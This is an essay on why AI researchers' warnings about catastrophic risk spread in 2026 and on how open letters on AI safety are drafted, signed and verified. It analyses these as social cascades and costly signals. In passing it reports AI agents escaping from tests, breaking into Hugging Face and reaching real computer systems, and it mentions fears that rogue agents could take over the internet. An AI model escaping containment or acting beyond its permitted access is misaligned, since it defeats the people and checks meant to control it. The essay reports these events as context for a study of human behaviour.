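Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk, and he told The New York Times that he no longer believed general AI was decades away, as Lichtenberg recalled in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). He was 75 and had little to fear from an employer, so what had held him back was mostly the possible harm to Google. By his own account, he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider how this would affect the company, which he thought had behaved responsibly.

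Bengio, a professor in Montreal, could speak out without leaving a company, and he signed the pause letter in March, weeks before Hinton's departure. In an essay that August, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he described how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work could be dangerous, since this means questioning their own role and worth. None of the models covers this kind of silence, because people who avoid a painful conclusion are neither hiding a belief nor waiting to hear what others think.

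Both men said that the latest language models had made them expect human-level AI much sooner. This public evidence changed their private concern, and it could have done so for each of them separately. LeCun saw the same systems, knew what his two colleagues thought and went on dismissing the danger. In the simplest version of a cascade, the third expert copies the first two. That didn't happen at the top of the field, evidently because LeCun trusted his own judgement more than theirs.

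### Five days in September 2026

Other insiders had sounded worried that month before Jacob Coxon did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. That Sunday, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, warned in an essay that people could lose control of AI agents. On Tuesday 8 September, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research there, posted that he was asking himself for the first time "if things are moving too fast" and wasn't sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

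Coxon published his thread a few hours later. He was 27 and had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that he had resigned that day, that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In the post about his colleagues' fear of extinction, he added that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he heard "the same people express fear privately" (VandeHei and Allen, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He was directly accusing them of preference falsification, or at least of toning down their views in public.

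The thread's argument was narrower than many of the headlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on them, not fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to develop such systems. His complaints about the two employers differed. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had, but believed they had to build such systems first because nobody else would act responsibly.

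Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He argued that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared what the pressure to race would lead to.

The thread's reach was extraordinary, though view counts overstate how many people read it. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) says his posts reached "more than 100 million people overnight". But X, where he posted, counts views. Someone who scrolls past a post three times can add three views, and many people who add a view don't read it. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) puts the opening post at 159 million views by 10 September.

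Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon posted about his colleagues' fears, judging by the times shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct, gave the estimate that made the news, more than 10% over the next ten years, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, agreed and added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Joe Benton, a colleague who works on safety, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

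Others followed over the next day. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI quoted Hubinger's post and said that he didn't know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but that humanity would be lucky to find a safe path at the current pace. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said it was common among researchers there too. Drake Thomas of Anthropic responded to the suspicion that the warnings were marketing by saying that he would give up all his equity to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. Nobody had offered him that exchange, so he sacrificed less by saying this than Coxon did by resigning.

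The employees who spoke were still taking a risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The Information reported in *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* that the warning might complicate that sale. But agreeing with Coxon was probably safer at Anthropic than at most of its rivals, because Anthropic had spent years presenting itself as the company that took such dangers seriously and had endorsed the staff letter in July.

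Amodei's essay followed on the morning of Saturday 12 September. He warned that rogue agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six months. He wanted a slowdown, but wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them and endanger national security. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

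Coxon and Amodei shared a concern but differed in what they asked for. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean stopping training or technical progress. The blogger paddo overstated the difference by concluding that Amodei had accepted the diagnosis and "prescribed the opposite", since a slowdown and a temporary ban both reduce speed. Still, the disagreement was large, and a reader who saw only the words "I agree" would have missed it.

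The other company leaders agreed with the essay in less than a day. According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared, Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Hassabis agreed at 7 p.m. but said the details needed work. Musk's support surprised people because, although he had signed the pause letter in 2023, he had stayed out of the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown.

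### Why earlier resignations stayed small

Insiders had been leaving with similar warnings for years. In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI, where he had helped lead the work on controlling future systems, and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, by Lichtenberg's count. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, resigned the same month. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards research team, writing that "the world is in peril". All three were more senior than Coxon, but none prompted a comparable public response from colleagues.

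Comparisons of reach depend on when views are counted. Lichtenberg reports about one million views for Sharma after 48 hours, while Rubacek (2026), in *The World Is In Peril*, put the figure above 14 million later that month. By 13 September, Coxon's opening post had 169 million views, 28 times Leike's total but only about 12 times Sharma's later figure, which is still too large a difference to be explained by when the views were counted.

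One explanation for the spread of Coxon's thread is that his colleagues backed him. After earlier resignations, paddo argues, the colleagues who remained stayed silent, but this time they confirmed the claim. The view counts lend this some support. Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views and the Coxon post it quoted had 24.1 million, according to figures Zeteo copied on 10 September. But the thread had begun to spread before Hubinger replied, and its huge audience may have drawn colleagues into the conversation.

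Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, put more weight on the circumstances. Lambert (2026), *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had dried out by September. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had also got out of a test and into real computer systems. The two companies announced these incidents about a week apart. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. On this account, almost any resignation at that point would have spread alarm, and Coxon's happened to be the one that did.

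Ben Goertzel, who has long worked towards human-level AI, offers a less innocent explanation. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he accepts that Coxon's fear was sincere but argues that an organised network of people worried about AI helped him plan the publicity. Sceptics noticed that The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within a quarter of an hour. The blogger paddo reports these details and replies that anyone who leaves with a message prepares it this way. Preparation can explain the fast start, but it can't easily explain why serving employees at two companies endorsed the claim under their own names, unless they too were part of the plan, and no evidence of that has come out.

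### Which model fits

Zvi Mowshowitz called the September events a preference cascade, a popular name for the sudden collapse of Kuran's preference falsification. The label fits some of what happened. Several employees described beliefs they had held for a long time, and Turner said that preventing such a catastrophe had been his day job, but they spoke only after someone else had. People who still had jobs to lose followed a person who had already resigned, as one would expect if those with more to lose wait for others to speak first.

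But much of the concern was already public. Hubinger had published research for years on how AI systems might deceive the people who train them. Amodei had signed the extinction statement in 2023 and published a 20,000-word warning about AI in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended that essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The September warnings were new in their bluntness and in how many people spoke bluntly in the same week. Pachocki's timing is also hard to explain with the simplest version of the threshold model, because he had one of the most senior jobs in the industry and spoke two days before Coxon. His threshold could have been low, but if thresholds are inferred from the order in which people spoke, the model can fit any order and predicts nothing. Testing it would require a separate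 measure of what each person stood to lose.

Information cascades explain the employees' behaviour less well. Hubinger, Marks and Turner said that Coxon had described what they and their colleagues already thought, not that he had persuaded them. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, counted hundreds of responses from the wider industry, some alarmed and others doubtful, whereas in a cascade the doubts should have died out.

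A cascade may have happened at an earlier stage, however. Wang's remark that the view was common among her peers doesn't show how they came to hold it. Agreement among a dozen of them is much stronger evidence than one person's opinion if each reached the view separately through their own work, but if they picked it up from a few respected colleagues and a shared reading list, the dozen may add little to the evidence from the first two or three. People outside the field are even more exposed to this problem, since most have no evidence of their own and can only go by how many experts seem to agree.

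Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon's three years inside two companies put him in a good position to testify to what people there were thinking. Marcus also argued that some of Coxon's claims about what AI would do were speculation outside his expertise. When Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon, they made his testimony about what people at the companies thought much more credible. They added far less to the case that AI will kill anyone, because they offered estimates and no new findings.

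Common knowledge best explains why an old message had a new effect. Anyone who followed the subject already knew that many researchers gave extinction a probability of 5% or 10%. But as Newton observed, most people had dismissed the danger as fantasy, partly because the companies warning of it had so many other motives. A thread with a visible counter above 100 million resembles Chwe's popular television programme because each reader could see that a vast number of others had read it. An employee at OpenAI could assume that colleagues, managers and friends at Anthropic had all seen it and would know what a reply was about.

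The behaviour of the chief executives also fits this model. Each had reason to fear slowing down alone, and so to wait until the others visibly agreed. But the nine hours on 12 September may make the spread look more spontaneous than it was. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman told Fortune that safety work would delay OpenAI's share sale, so he had reached part of his position before the essay was public. If the four men had also talked to one another beforehand, they were using the posts to announce an agreement, and the order of the posts is not evidence of who influenced whom.

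An alternative to all of these explanations is that the experts were reacting to the same events rather than to each other. Pachocki, Ball, Clark and Coxon had all seen agents escape that summer and startling results come out that week. Each might have spoken that week even if the others had said nothing. The shared trigger probably explains why the warnings came in September rather than in March, but it is a weaker explanation for why Hubinger wrote what he did 83 minutes after Coxon and in reply to him.

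Better records could help separate these explanations. Suppose a company had anonymously asked its staff for their estimates in August and again in late September. If estimates held steady while public statements jumped, that would point to thresholds or common knowledge. If estimates rose most among people who had read their colleagues' posts, that would suggest a cascade. If they rose by a similar amount among people who had followed only the technical news, that would suggest a shared trigger. Distinguishing thresholds from common knowledge is harder. Researchers would have to tell some employees privately how many of their colleagues were worried, tell others in front of one another, and then see which group was more willing to speak.

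No such survey or experiment from a frontier company is public. Least is known about the people who did nothing. Zeteo listed nine insiders, including Coxon, who had sounded the alarm, in an industry that employs many thousands. The others may have disagreed, been afraid or been busy, and their silence doesn't show which. People who organise open letters know a little more, because they approach colleagues one at a time and hear some of their reasons for refusing.

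## How an open letter is written and its signatories recruited

The organisers of an open letter do most of their work before it is published. In private, they decide whom to address, how to describe the danger and what to ask for, and they collect the first signatures. They also have to verify signatories' identities, and they usually keep accepting signatures after publication. Almost all of these decisions affect who will sign, so the finished letter partly reflects what the organisers thought other people would accept.

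### From the first draft to release

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the March 2023 pause letter in consultation with the heads of several AI non-profits and with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Bengio and Russell also signed it. Most signatories had no part in writing the letter and learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. Organisers who consult famous experts early get useful criticism, and they may also get names to show the next people they approach.

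The Center for AI Safety similarly began by sharing its May 2023 extinction statement with a few experts, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. By the time of its release, the statement had a very mixed list of signatories. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic at the top, and a former prime minister of Nepal, an Apollo astronaut and the musician Grimes further down. The center labels signatories as either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", which helps readers who care only about the scientists.

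The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier*, the staff letter of July 2026, also put senior people first. The first six names on the letter's site are those of chief scientists and similar officers at five competing companies, and Dario Amodei's is seventh. Mowshowitz noticed that the best-known employees had signed at a far higher rate than staff in general, and inferred that the organisers had concentrated on them.

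Choosing whom to address is hard because the people signatories can influence may be unable to do what the letter asks. The pause letter asked AI companies to act, and governments to step in if the companies didn't do so quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* appealed directly to the US government, arguing that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy called it the first reasonable letter of its kind because it asked the government for something the companies couldn't do by themselves.

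A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter objected that employees have power over their managers but very little over Washington. OpenAI's staff had used their power within the company when they wrote to the board to demand Sam Altman's return as chief executive. The reader doubted that a government reluctant to let international bodies decide about military technology would listen to employees. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied in effect that officials know they lack expertise, and that a credible public statement gives them cover to act. Both may be right, since a letter to an employer has more force, but one employer can't slow the whole industry.

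### Strength and breadth

Each claim organisers add to a letter gives somebody a reason not to sign. They can keep that person by removing or softening the claim, but this makes the letter less informative.

Suppose that a draft makes several separate claims, that 90% of the people approached accept each one, and that people sign only if they accept them all. If the objections are unrelated, the share who sign falls quickly:

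- With one claim, 90% sign.
- With five claims, 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% sign.
- With thirty claims, 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% sign.

The real loss of signatories is smaller, because somebody who objects to one strict rule will often object to the next, and many people sign texts they only mostly agree with. The Future of Life Institute admitted that not all signatories of the pause letter agreed with it completely. But Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety evidently worried about something like this loss when he kept the extinction statement to 22 words. He told The New York Times that the center hadn't wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". He also told Fortune (2023) that readers of such a menu may miss the main point, a problem that would remain even if everyone signed.

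Four letters show how differently organisers have handled the problem:

| Letter | Addressee | Danger | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI companies, then governments | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilisation | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Extinction | Treat the risk as a global priority |
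| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | Economic upheaval, loss of control and civil liberties, possibly extinction | A ban until two conditions hold |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government | AI progress that outruns people's ability to understand or control it | Help to build the tools for a later slowdown |

The pause letter is the longest and most detailed of the four. Its drafters wrote much of their diagnosis as questions, such as whether people should automate away all jobs or risk losing control of civilisation, which let them raise frightening outcomes without saying how likely these were. They also quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review might become important "at some point" before companies trained new systems, and added, "That point is now." This made it easier for OpenAI to dispute the timing than the principle.

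The Future of Life Institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for AI-generated content, an auditing system, legal liability for harm, funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

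Such detail gives critics a lot to attack. Within nine days, the institute had to explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and it suggested measuring this by the amount of computation used in training. It defended the six-month pause by arguing that other countries could not catch up in that time, but conceded that the work of governance would take longer, so a reader could reasonably ask what would happen when the pause ended.

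The extinction statement avoided these questions by not proposing a remedy. Its signatories called for making the risk of extinction "a global priority" but, as DW pointed out, did not say how to reduce it or who should be responsible. Although they warned of the worst possible outcome, a chief executive could sign the statement and still approve a larger training run without contradicting it.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 is nearly as short but demands much more. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* describes a preamble warning that companies are racing to build AI that outdoes people at nearly every cognitive task within the coming decade.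 The text doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how broad it would have to be. This lets people who expect a consensus within five years sign alongside people who expect the ban to be permanent. The institute also published a poll with the statement, and Fortune (2025) reported that the public generally agreed with the text.

The signatories broadly fit the trade-off. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares the first three texts. Apart from Elon Musk, no leader of an AI company supported the pause letter. The heads of all the major AI companies signed the extinction statement, but none had signed the superintelligence statement by the end of October 2025. The letters also came from different organisers in different years, and executives, unlike professors, have a commercial reason to refuse a ban, so three letters are too few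 to isolate the effect of the wording.

Breadth also depends on which people one counts. The superintelligence statement made the strongest demand of the four, a ban, which may have kept chief executives from signing but didn't put off the public. The Future of Life Institute eventually counted 134,015 signatures for it, more than four times the pause letter's 31,810. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* said the signatories, who included five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders, were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

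### Was *Pacing the Frontier* too vague?

The demands in the staff letter of July 2026 fall between those of the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement. The signatories wanted more than for AI risk to be treated as a priority, but they did not ask for a slowdown. They wrote of a "real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and did not mention extinction.

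Mowshowitz thought the letter was masterfully drafted and pointed to three choices. The drafters asked for preparation instead of immediate action. They wrote "pace", which lacks the history of "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". And they didn't spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be. People could therefore sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down, and without accepting a particular view of the danger. He placed the letter on the Pareto frontier, meaning that the drafters couldn't have said more without losing signatories.

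The list supports him to some extent. It includes Jacob Coxon, who worked at Anthropic when akrolsmir copied the names in July and resigned in September, saying a temporary ban might be necessary. It also includes viemccoy, who wrote on signing that he was "not in favor of stopping". The organisers also let signatories like these speak plainly in personal comments published beside the letter, of which there were 76 at one point. A signatory could write about an intelligence explosion there without needing more than a thousand colleagues to agree.

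Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, thought the letter badly understated the danger. Mowshowitz quotes his criticism clause by clause. The letter opens by saying that AI could help create a much better future, but this is not guaranteed. Soares replied that experts were really arguing about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was between 2% and 20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would accept a statement that began with how much the bridge could improve commutes.

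He praised the sentence about AI outrunning human control and the admission that society might need to buy time. But he thought the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean the problem of AI agents breaking out of tests, while many signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity. He also objected to the promise of "security measures" and stronger oversight, because he expected neither to contain a superintelligent system that could improve itself. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

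Mowshowitz conceded that he would have preferred Soares's clause, and he thought the word "may" ought to have made it acceptable. But he believed that many signatories would not have signed a letter that said "stop". He confirmed that "address emerging risks" was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defended that choice. He thought that security and oversight would not be enough, but that people who agree they are necessary have taken a first step.

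Soares and Mowshowitz also disagreed about the clause with which the drafters introduced their request, "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Soares took it as an attempt to pretend that the companies had things under control. Mowshowitz took it as a pitch to the White House, which might find it easier to extend an existing policy than to start a new one. Mowshowitz's reading suits a letter to the US government, but the clause could easily reassure members of the public in the way Soares feared.

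The two men agree about most of the danger but disagree about what the letter was for. Softening a sentence to get a famous name was reasonable if the letter was meant to show officials that senior people at rival companies wanted the same thing. It did harm if the letter was meant to tell the public what these people believe, because an ordinary reader can't tell what the drafters left out. The vagueness was a problem even among specialists. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* described the request as "vague", and the policy researcher Tim Fist noted that the letter didn't specify what form an intervention would take or include evidence that would convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz replied that including either would have been a serious mistake.

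Neither he nor Soares could say how many people the stronger clause would have put off. Organisers could find out by showing two versions of a draft to small, randomly chosen groups of employees and asking who would sign. There is no public sign that anyone did this for *Pacing the Frontier*, so the claim that its wording was as strong as it could be is still an informed guess.

### A narrow letter and a broad one

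About 400 scientists from 34 countries took a narrower approach on 13 October 2026, after a summer in which AI models had repeatedly escaped from tests. They called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public (Reuters (2026), *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*). David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said that the group drafted the letter after talking with people in AI and computer security (Nichols (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The signatories also wanted developers to start "airgapping" such models immediately, which means disconnecting them from the internet (Landymore (2026), *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*).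 A computer scientist could support these demands without believing that AI will cause human extinction, because the escapes had already happened. Hinton and Bengio signed the letter. Yann LeCun did not, although his view that the incidents were mostly engineering failures is compatible with wanting better engineering.

The organisers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published on 4 March 2026, sought out organisations instead of relying on experts. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a Future of Life Institute press release, says the coalition wrote the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. About 90 people attended that meeting in January, and none knew who else was coming until they entered the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The secrecy meant that nobody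 could refuse to come because of another guest. Trade unions, evangelical groups and progressive campaigners all backed the result, as did Steve Bannon, once a strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama. The declaration has 33 principles, ranging from a ban on superintelligence to labels on chatbots, so by the earlier arithmetic almost nobody should have signed. The Future of Life Institute got round this by asking signatories to agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, still attached its own statement, which put work at the centre and rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) later listed 908 people and 313 organisations. An organisation can bring a mailing list and lobbyists that a professor lacks, but its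 signature doesn't show that its members share the view.

### Checking and counting the names

The pause letter nearly lost its credibility in its first days because its list of signatories included people who had never signed. The Future of Life Institute had sent the letter out under embargo, but somebody shared it early on social media, and the signing form was evidently open. The institute called the false names incorrect and malicious additions, tightened its procedure, and then vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

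Organisers have several ways to check a signature. The Center for AI Safety sends signatories a verification link that expires, and explains that this protects "signatory integrity". Clicking the link proves only that someone can read messages sent to that address. An address at a university or company is better evidence because the institution decides who gets one. The organisers of the Pro-Human declaration ask for such an address where possible. For a staff letter, organisers can ask for a message from a work account or a photograph of a staff badge.

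Rules against false signatures are less effective when nobody has to check the names. The superintelligence statement runs on OpenLetter.net, whose *Terms of Service* (2024) forbid users to impersonate others or lie about their affiliation. But the operator also says it has no duty to review what users submit. It can delete a false name that somebody reports, but a false name may go unnoticed among tens of thousands of unfamiliar ones.

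Employees who sign face a particular difficulty, because the best proof of where they work is also the easiest for their employer to trace. When *We Will Not Be Divided* circulated in February 2026, its organisers verified every signatory and let each choose whether to be named. The US Department of War wanted permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had refused, and the department was negotiating with Google and OpenAI. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, more than 450 employees of those two companies signed the letter, which asked their leaders to refuse as well. Almost 400 worked at Google, and about half of all signatories withheld their names. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group.

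The signatories argued that the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They reasoned that this pressure works only while employees don't know where their counterparts stand. Anonymous signatures help counter it because an engineer at OpenAI can learn that hundreds of people at Google would refuse, even without knowing their names, but the engineer has to trust the organisers' count.

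Other letters have had the same purpose. According to its preamble, the extinction statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. John Schulman signed *Pacing the Frontier* for the same reason, and added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Such a letter depends heavily on verifying signatures, because one exposed fake gives readers a reason to doubt the other names.

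Organisers sometimes change the name a signatory gives them. One well-known OpenAI employee appears on *Pacing the Frontier* only as "Roon", his online pseudonym. He said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had decided the pseudonym was "cooler". They may also have realised that more people would recognise it.

The number of signatories keeps changing after publication, so reports of the same letter give different totals. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 on its first day and 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) later gave a figure above 1,300. The superintelligence statement grew far more, from just over 1,000 names to more than 50,000 and then 134,015. A growing total gives campaigners something new to announce, but people who join a famous list are in a different position from those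 who signed when it was short.

### Signing only if enough others do

An embargo gives early signatories some protection, since they don't appear in public alone, but they have to trust the organisers to find more people. An assurance contract addresses this by making each person's commitment take effect only if enough others commit too. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, taking backers' money only if a project reaches its target. For an open letter, the organiser keeps all the names secret until the list reaches a number announced in advance, and never releases them if it falls short.

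Suppose that 80 employees of a company agree with a letter but differ in how much company they need:

- 10 would sign alone.
- 30 would sign only if the published list had at least 40 names, including their own.
- 40 would sign only if it had at least 80.

If the organiser publishes each name as it arrives, the list stops at 10 names. If the organiser promises to publish nothing until there are 80 names, all 80 people can safely sign, because each will appear either on a list of 80 or not at all. The promise removes the need to wait for others, which keeps people silent in Granovetter's model, so more people sign even though nobody has become braver or more worried.

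The result depends on the target the organiser picks. With a target of 40, the first two groups sign and the organiser publishes 40 names, but the last group stays away because anyone who joined would be only the forty-first signatory. With a target of 100, all 80 people might sign, but no names would be published, not even those of the 10 who were willing to speak alone. Opponents could then point out that the campaign had failed to find 100 supporters.

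Signatories also have to trust whoever holds the list. The leak of the pause letter shows that an embargo can fail, and a leaked list of 30 employees would expose people who wanted to be named only as part of a large group. An organiser can reduce this risk by deleting the names if the campaign misses its deadline, but signatories would have to trust the organiser to do it.

In May 2026, a proposal on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, applied this idea to stopping work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggested a conditional pledge, under which researchers would pause their work if enough others pledged to do the same. Such a pledge is much harder to arrange than a letter, because a signatory has nothing more to do once the list is public, while a researcher who pledges to pause must then stop work and may lose pay or a job. If anyone quietly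 carries on, the others have a reason to return. Organisers would probably also need a separate minimum for each company, not just a total, because if nearly all the pledges came from one company, its rivals could overtake it.

This helps explain the proposal's recommendation to survey researchers first. An organiser who knew the three groups in the example would choose a target of 80, but one who had to guess could easily choose 40 or 100.

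## What a signature does and does not tell you

An open letter lists names and job titles, but it usually doesn't show how many people declined to sign, what each signatory thinks of the text, or what they gave up by signing. The list is still evidence of private concern, though weaker evidence if many people would have signed without being worried.

### Why the price of signing matters

Economists have studied this problem in hiring, where every applicant claims to be good at the job. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how an employer might learn something from a diploma even if studying makes nobody more productive. In its example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A given amount of education is twice as burdensome for the less productive workers, counting time and effort as well as money.

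Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with a diploma and 1 to everyone else, and that the diploma costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75.

- A less productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and would do better to take the wage of 1.
- A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than 1.

Only the more productive workers study, so the employer can trust the diploma. If an easier diploma cost the less productive workers 0.5 and the more productive workers 0.25, everyone would study and the employer would learn nothing. The employer would also learn nothing if any diploma cost both groups the same amount, because they would make the same choice.

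A costly signal is an act that is believable because someone who did not mean it would not find it worth doing. Signing an open letter therefore signals worry only if it is worthwhile for a worried person and not for an unworried one. Being difficult is not enough. Spence counted psychological costs too, and these matter for open letters because worried people may find silence painful, while unworried people may dislike putting their names to something they think is silly.

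An anonymous citizen risks almost nothing by signing a letter, a tenured professor may risk some standing, and an employee of a frontier company may risk a job. A chief executive may have the most money at stake but can also gain the most, so one who isn't worried at all may still benefit overall from signing. An employee whose company dislikes the letter has much less to gain, so that employee's signature is the best evidence of private concern among the four.

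How much employees risk by signing also depends on what the text says and when they sign it. In October 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the call to ban superintelligence. Nine months later, 863 employees of those two companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, by akrolsmir's count. Employees' worry may well have grown in between, after AI agents had escaped from tests. But the new text was much milder, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* shows that both companies had backed coordinated slowing in June, so employees who signed in July were agreeing with their employers.

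At a company whose chief executive has signed, an unworried employee might add their name to please the boss, but signing anonymously would not achieve that. So although an anonymous signature carries less personal risk than a named one, it may be better evidence of concern at such a company, provided that the organisers have checked that the signer works there.

### From a name to a probability

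Bayes' rule gives the exact relation between a signature and what a reader should conclude from it:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(sign if worried) ÷ P(sign if not worried)

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A reader's prior odds are the ones they would give before seeing the signature, and their posterior odds are the ones they would give after. The ratio of the two signing probabilities is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the signature is if the claim is true than if it is false.

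In a hypothetical company with 400 employees, 100 worry about a catastrophe. Before anyone signs, the odds that a given employee is worried are 100 to 300, or 1 to 3. The organisers could circulate a sharp text that mentions extinction, which 10% of the worried employees and 1% of the others would sign. Or they could circulate a vague one about responsible development, which 20% of the worried employees and 10% of the others would sign.

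| | Sharp text | Vague text |
|---|---|---|
| Worried signatories | 10 | 20 |
| Unworried signatories | 3 | 30 |
| All signatories | 13 | 50 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 2 |
| Chance that a signatory is worried | 77% | 40% |

The vague text attracts almost four times as many signatories, but most of them aren't worried.

The same rule applies to people who don't sign. With the sharp text, 90% of the worried employees and 99% of the others don't sign, so the likelihood ratio for not signing is 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. The chance that a non-signatory is worried is 23%, barely below the 25% the reader started with. Anyone who treated the 387 non-signatories as opponents would be wrong about at least 90 of them.

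The percentages in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for an AI letter. To measure them, a researcher would have to ask employees anonymously how worried they were and whether they had signed.

### When a thousand names carry the weight of ten

Readers often want to know whether the signatories are right as well as sincere. A long list of names is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems, because people who rely on the same sources tend to make the same mistakes.

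Suppose that n researchers each estimate how dangerous AI is, and that their errors are equally large on average. If the errors are unrelated, many of them cancel out, and the average of the n estimates has a variance (a standard measure of error) n times smaller than that of a single estimate. If the errors have an average correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the variance shrinks by a smaller factor:

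n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

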